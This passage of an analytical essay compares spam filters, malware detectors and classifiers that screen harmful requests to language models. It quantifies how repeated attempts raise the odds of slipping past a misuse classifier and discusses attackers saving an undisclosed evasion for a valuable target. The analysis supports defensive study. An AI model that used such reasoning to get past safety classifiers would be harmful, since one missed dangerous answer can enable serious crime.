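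Retraining helps, but the extended *TESSERACT* (2024) reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. Evasion does not cause all of the decay, because honest developers also change how they write apps. These experiments measure how fast a detector's performance decays, and a further test would be needed to measure how much of that decay evasion causes.

The 2018 study evaluates active learning as one way to keep a classifier up to date. In active learning, people label only the samples likely to improve the classifier most. If a company receives 100,000 new apps a month and its analysts examine 1% of them for ten minutes each, the work takes 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. A company with many customers can easily pay for that. But the analysts' work protects against later copies of a malicious program, so it helps a customer much less if the first copy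 has already damaged their computer.

### Screening requests to language models

Many AI companies use classifiers to block requests for help with serious crimes, such as making a biological weapon. Persistent, skilled testers have repeatedly got past these classifiers, though stronger ones have made this slower and more laborious. Much the same is true of spam filters, but a spam filter that misses one message in a thousand only lets through an occasional advertisement, while a misuse classifier with the same miss rate may let someone get the one answer they need to commit a serious crime.

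Persistence raises the attacker's chances quickly:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − miss rate)^attempts

If a filter misses 0.1% of attempts, someone who tries a hundred times has about a 10% chance of getting through at least once, and someone who tries a thousand times has a 63% chance. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Someone who repeats almost the same request will do worse, and someone who learns from each refusal will do better.

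The provider can make attempts more expensive by closing accounts. If it closes each account after five blocked requests, a thousand attempts take 200 accounts, which would cost $274 at the $1.37 one shop charged for a Gmail account. That would deter a curious teenager but not a well-funded group. A pill seller, by comparison, would need to get 137,000 messages into inboxes to earn $274. Raising the cost of an attempt works well against spam because each success earns little, but it works less well the more the attacker wants one particular answer.

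The threshold is also harder to set. Dangerous requests are very rare, while most incoming mail in the earlier examples was spam. Suppose one request in a million is dangerous, which gives an average request a log-odds score of −13.8. A wrongly refused request does 10 cents of harm, and a missed dangerous one does $10,000 on average. By the rule for spam filters, the threshold is ln(0.1 / 10,000), or −11.5. The classifier should then refuse any request whose wording is ten times as common in dangerous requests as in harmless ones, which would include many questions from students and doctors.

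If the average harm of a miss is $1 million, the threshold falls to −16.1. Even a request with no suspicious wording scores above that, so the rule would refuse everyone. No provider would do that, and no adjustment of the threshold solves the problem. The provider can instead refuse a few narrow subjects entirely, or answer questions about them only for customers whose identity and work it has checked. Others can also reduce the harm from a miss. For example, suppliers can check who buys the materials needed to make a weapon. Those materials may be a choke point, as banks were for the pill trade.

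Most misuse is far less serious. A criminal who gets past a classifier for help with a phishing email saves some time, but the email still has to pass the recipient's spam filter. For requests like this, a classifier that stops most attempts is useful even if it misses some, and experience with spam is a reasonable guide.

### Endless upkeep, or upkeep that works?

One reading of this record is that learned filters with opponents will always need repairs. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, supports this reading with two sources. Dalvi and colleagues showed that spammers change their mail in response to the classifier, and Biggio and Roli reviewed a decade of research on attacks against learning systems in 2018. By Li's account, Biggio and Roli describe a "reactive arms race", in which every new model gives attackers a reason to look for its weak points and every repair leads them to look for others.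 They conclude that retraining on past attacks cannot prevent new kinds of evasion, because attackers deliberately target whatever the current model relies on.

The other reading is that spam filters have needed such repairs for more than twenty years and email still works. The same paper by Li also gives this view some support. It lists spam classification among the tasks that AI "handles natively", and later uses spam on a hobbyists' forum as an example of an arms race that never settles.

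These readings conflict less than they seem to, because one is about whether the work ever ends and the other is about whether it is affordable. There is strong evidence that the work does not end, but the filter need not get steadily worse, and it did not in the repeated simulation by Dalvi and colleagues. Whether the upkeep is affordable depends on who pays for it and on what happens before each repair. Gmail can spread the cost over 3 billion users. Volunteers who run a forum for a few hundred hobbyists have far fewer people to share it, although few spammers will go to much trouble to reach so small a group.

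What happens before the repair matters more for the comparison with other filters:

harm before the repair = successful attacks per hour × hours until the repair × harm of each success

In the earlier example, a new spam variant put 45,000 extra messages an hour into inboxes. At 3.5 cents each, six hours of these messages waste about $9,450 worth of people's time, spread across so many people that hardly anyone notices. A single dangerous answer from a language model could do more harm in its first minute, and retraining the classifier afterwards would not undo it. The success of spam filters is therefore good evidence that upkeep can work where a single miss does little harm, but it is weak evidence about filters that have to stop the first attack.

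Reviews and malware detectors fall in between. Amazon deleted reviews too late to make buying them unprofitable, but it partly chose the delay, since it deleted reviews without the usual lag during the purge. The makers of malware detectors have a strong reason to respond quickly, but some of the damage is done by the time they do.

### Would a clever attacker hold back?

Both readings assume that attackers use a new trick as soon as they find it. They might instead use it sparingly, so that the defender has no reason to look for a remedy. A quiet period would then be weak evidence that a filter is secure.

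Hirota (2025), in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, gives a mathematical argument for holding back, but for a different reason. The adversary in this model wants to destroy as much of the benefit of other people's cooperation as possible, and can do so only once. If the benefit is growing, it may pay to wait. Ignoring costs, waiting one period is better than striking now if

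discount factor × (1 + growth rate) > 1

With a discount factor of 0.9 and growth of 20%, a loss worth 100 today is worth 108 if the adversary waits one period. With growth of 5%, it is worth only 94.5, so waiting is not worthwhile. This calculation does not include any fear of a better defence. Hirota puts spammers in a separate class of attackers, who want to get something past a defence and weigh that goal against the cost of evasion. Some attackers in this class are cautious and attack less intensely because they would lose a lot if detected, which is closer to the idea of not provoking the defender.

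The spam variant that earned $90 an hour would make $540 if the filter stopped it after six hours. At a tenth of that speed, it would make $900 if nobody noticed it for 100 hours, so such caution would pay. But if there is a 5% chance each hour that somebody else uses the same trick and exposes it, the expected income falls to about $179 for the slow campaign and $477 for the fast one. With many competitors, a spammer who holds back mostly leaves money for the others. Holding back makes more sense for someone who alone knows a way past a malware detector or a misuse classifier and is saving it for a valuable target.

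There is little direct evidence either way. Google suspected that spammers held back after the McColo shutdown, but the spammers may simply have had fewer working machines. Hirota notes that slow change alone does not show that somebody is deliberately maintaining a situation. An observer would also need to see what the actor does and estimate what would have happened without those actions.

An email provider could start with its archives to test whether spammers limit their use of working tricks. When it discovers a new trick, it can search old mail for the first use and compare the volume with what the sender could have sent. If the sender used the trick far below capacity for months, then sent a flood once the provider started blocking it, that would suggest restraint. Seized servers would help, because they can show both the sender's capacity and any working tricks the owner had not used.

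An experiment would be more convincing. A provider could randomly divide mailboxes into two groups, responding to new tricks at a fixed time in the first and as soon as the volume passes a set level in the second. Once attackers have learned the difference, those who hold back to avoid a response should send more to the first group, because sending more there doesn't bring the response forward. If they send the same amount to both, fear of a response probably isn't limiting them. A provider could not responsibly run this experiment on real dangerous requests to a misuse classifier, because one success may be all an attacker needs. It would have to rely on hired testers, who have different reasons to hold back.
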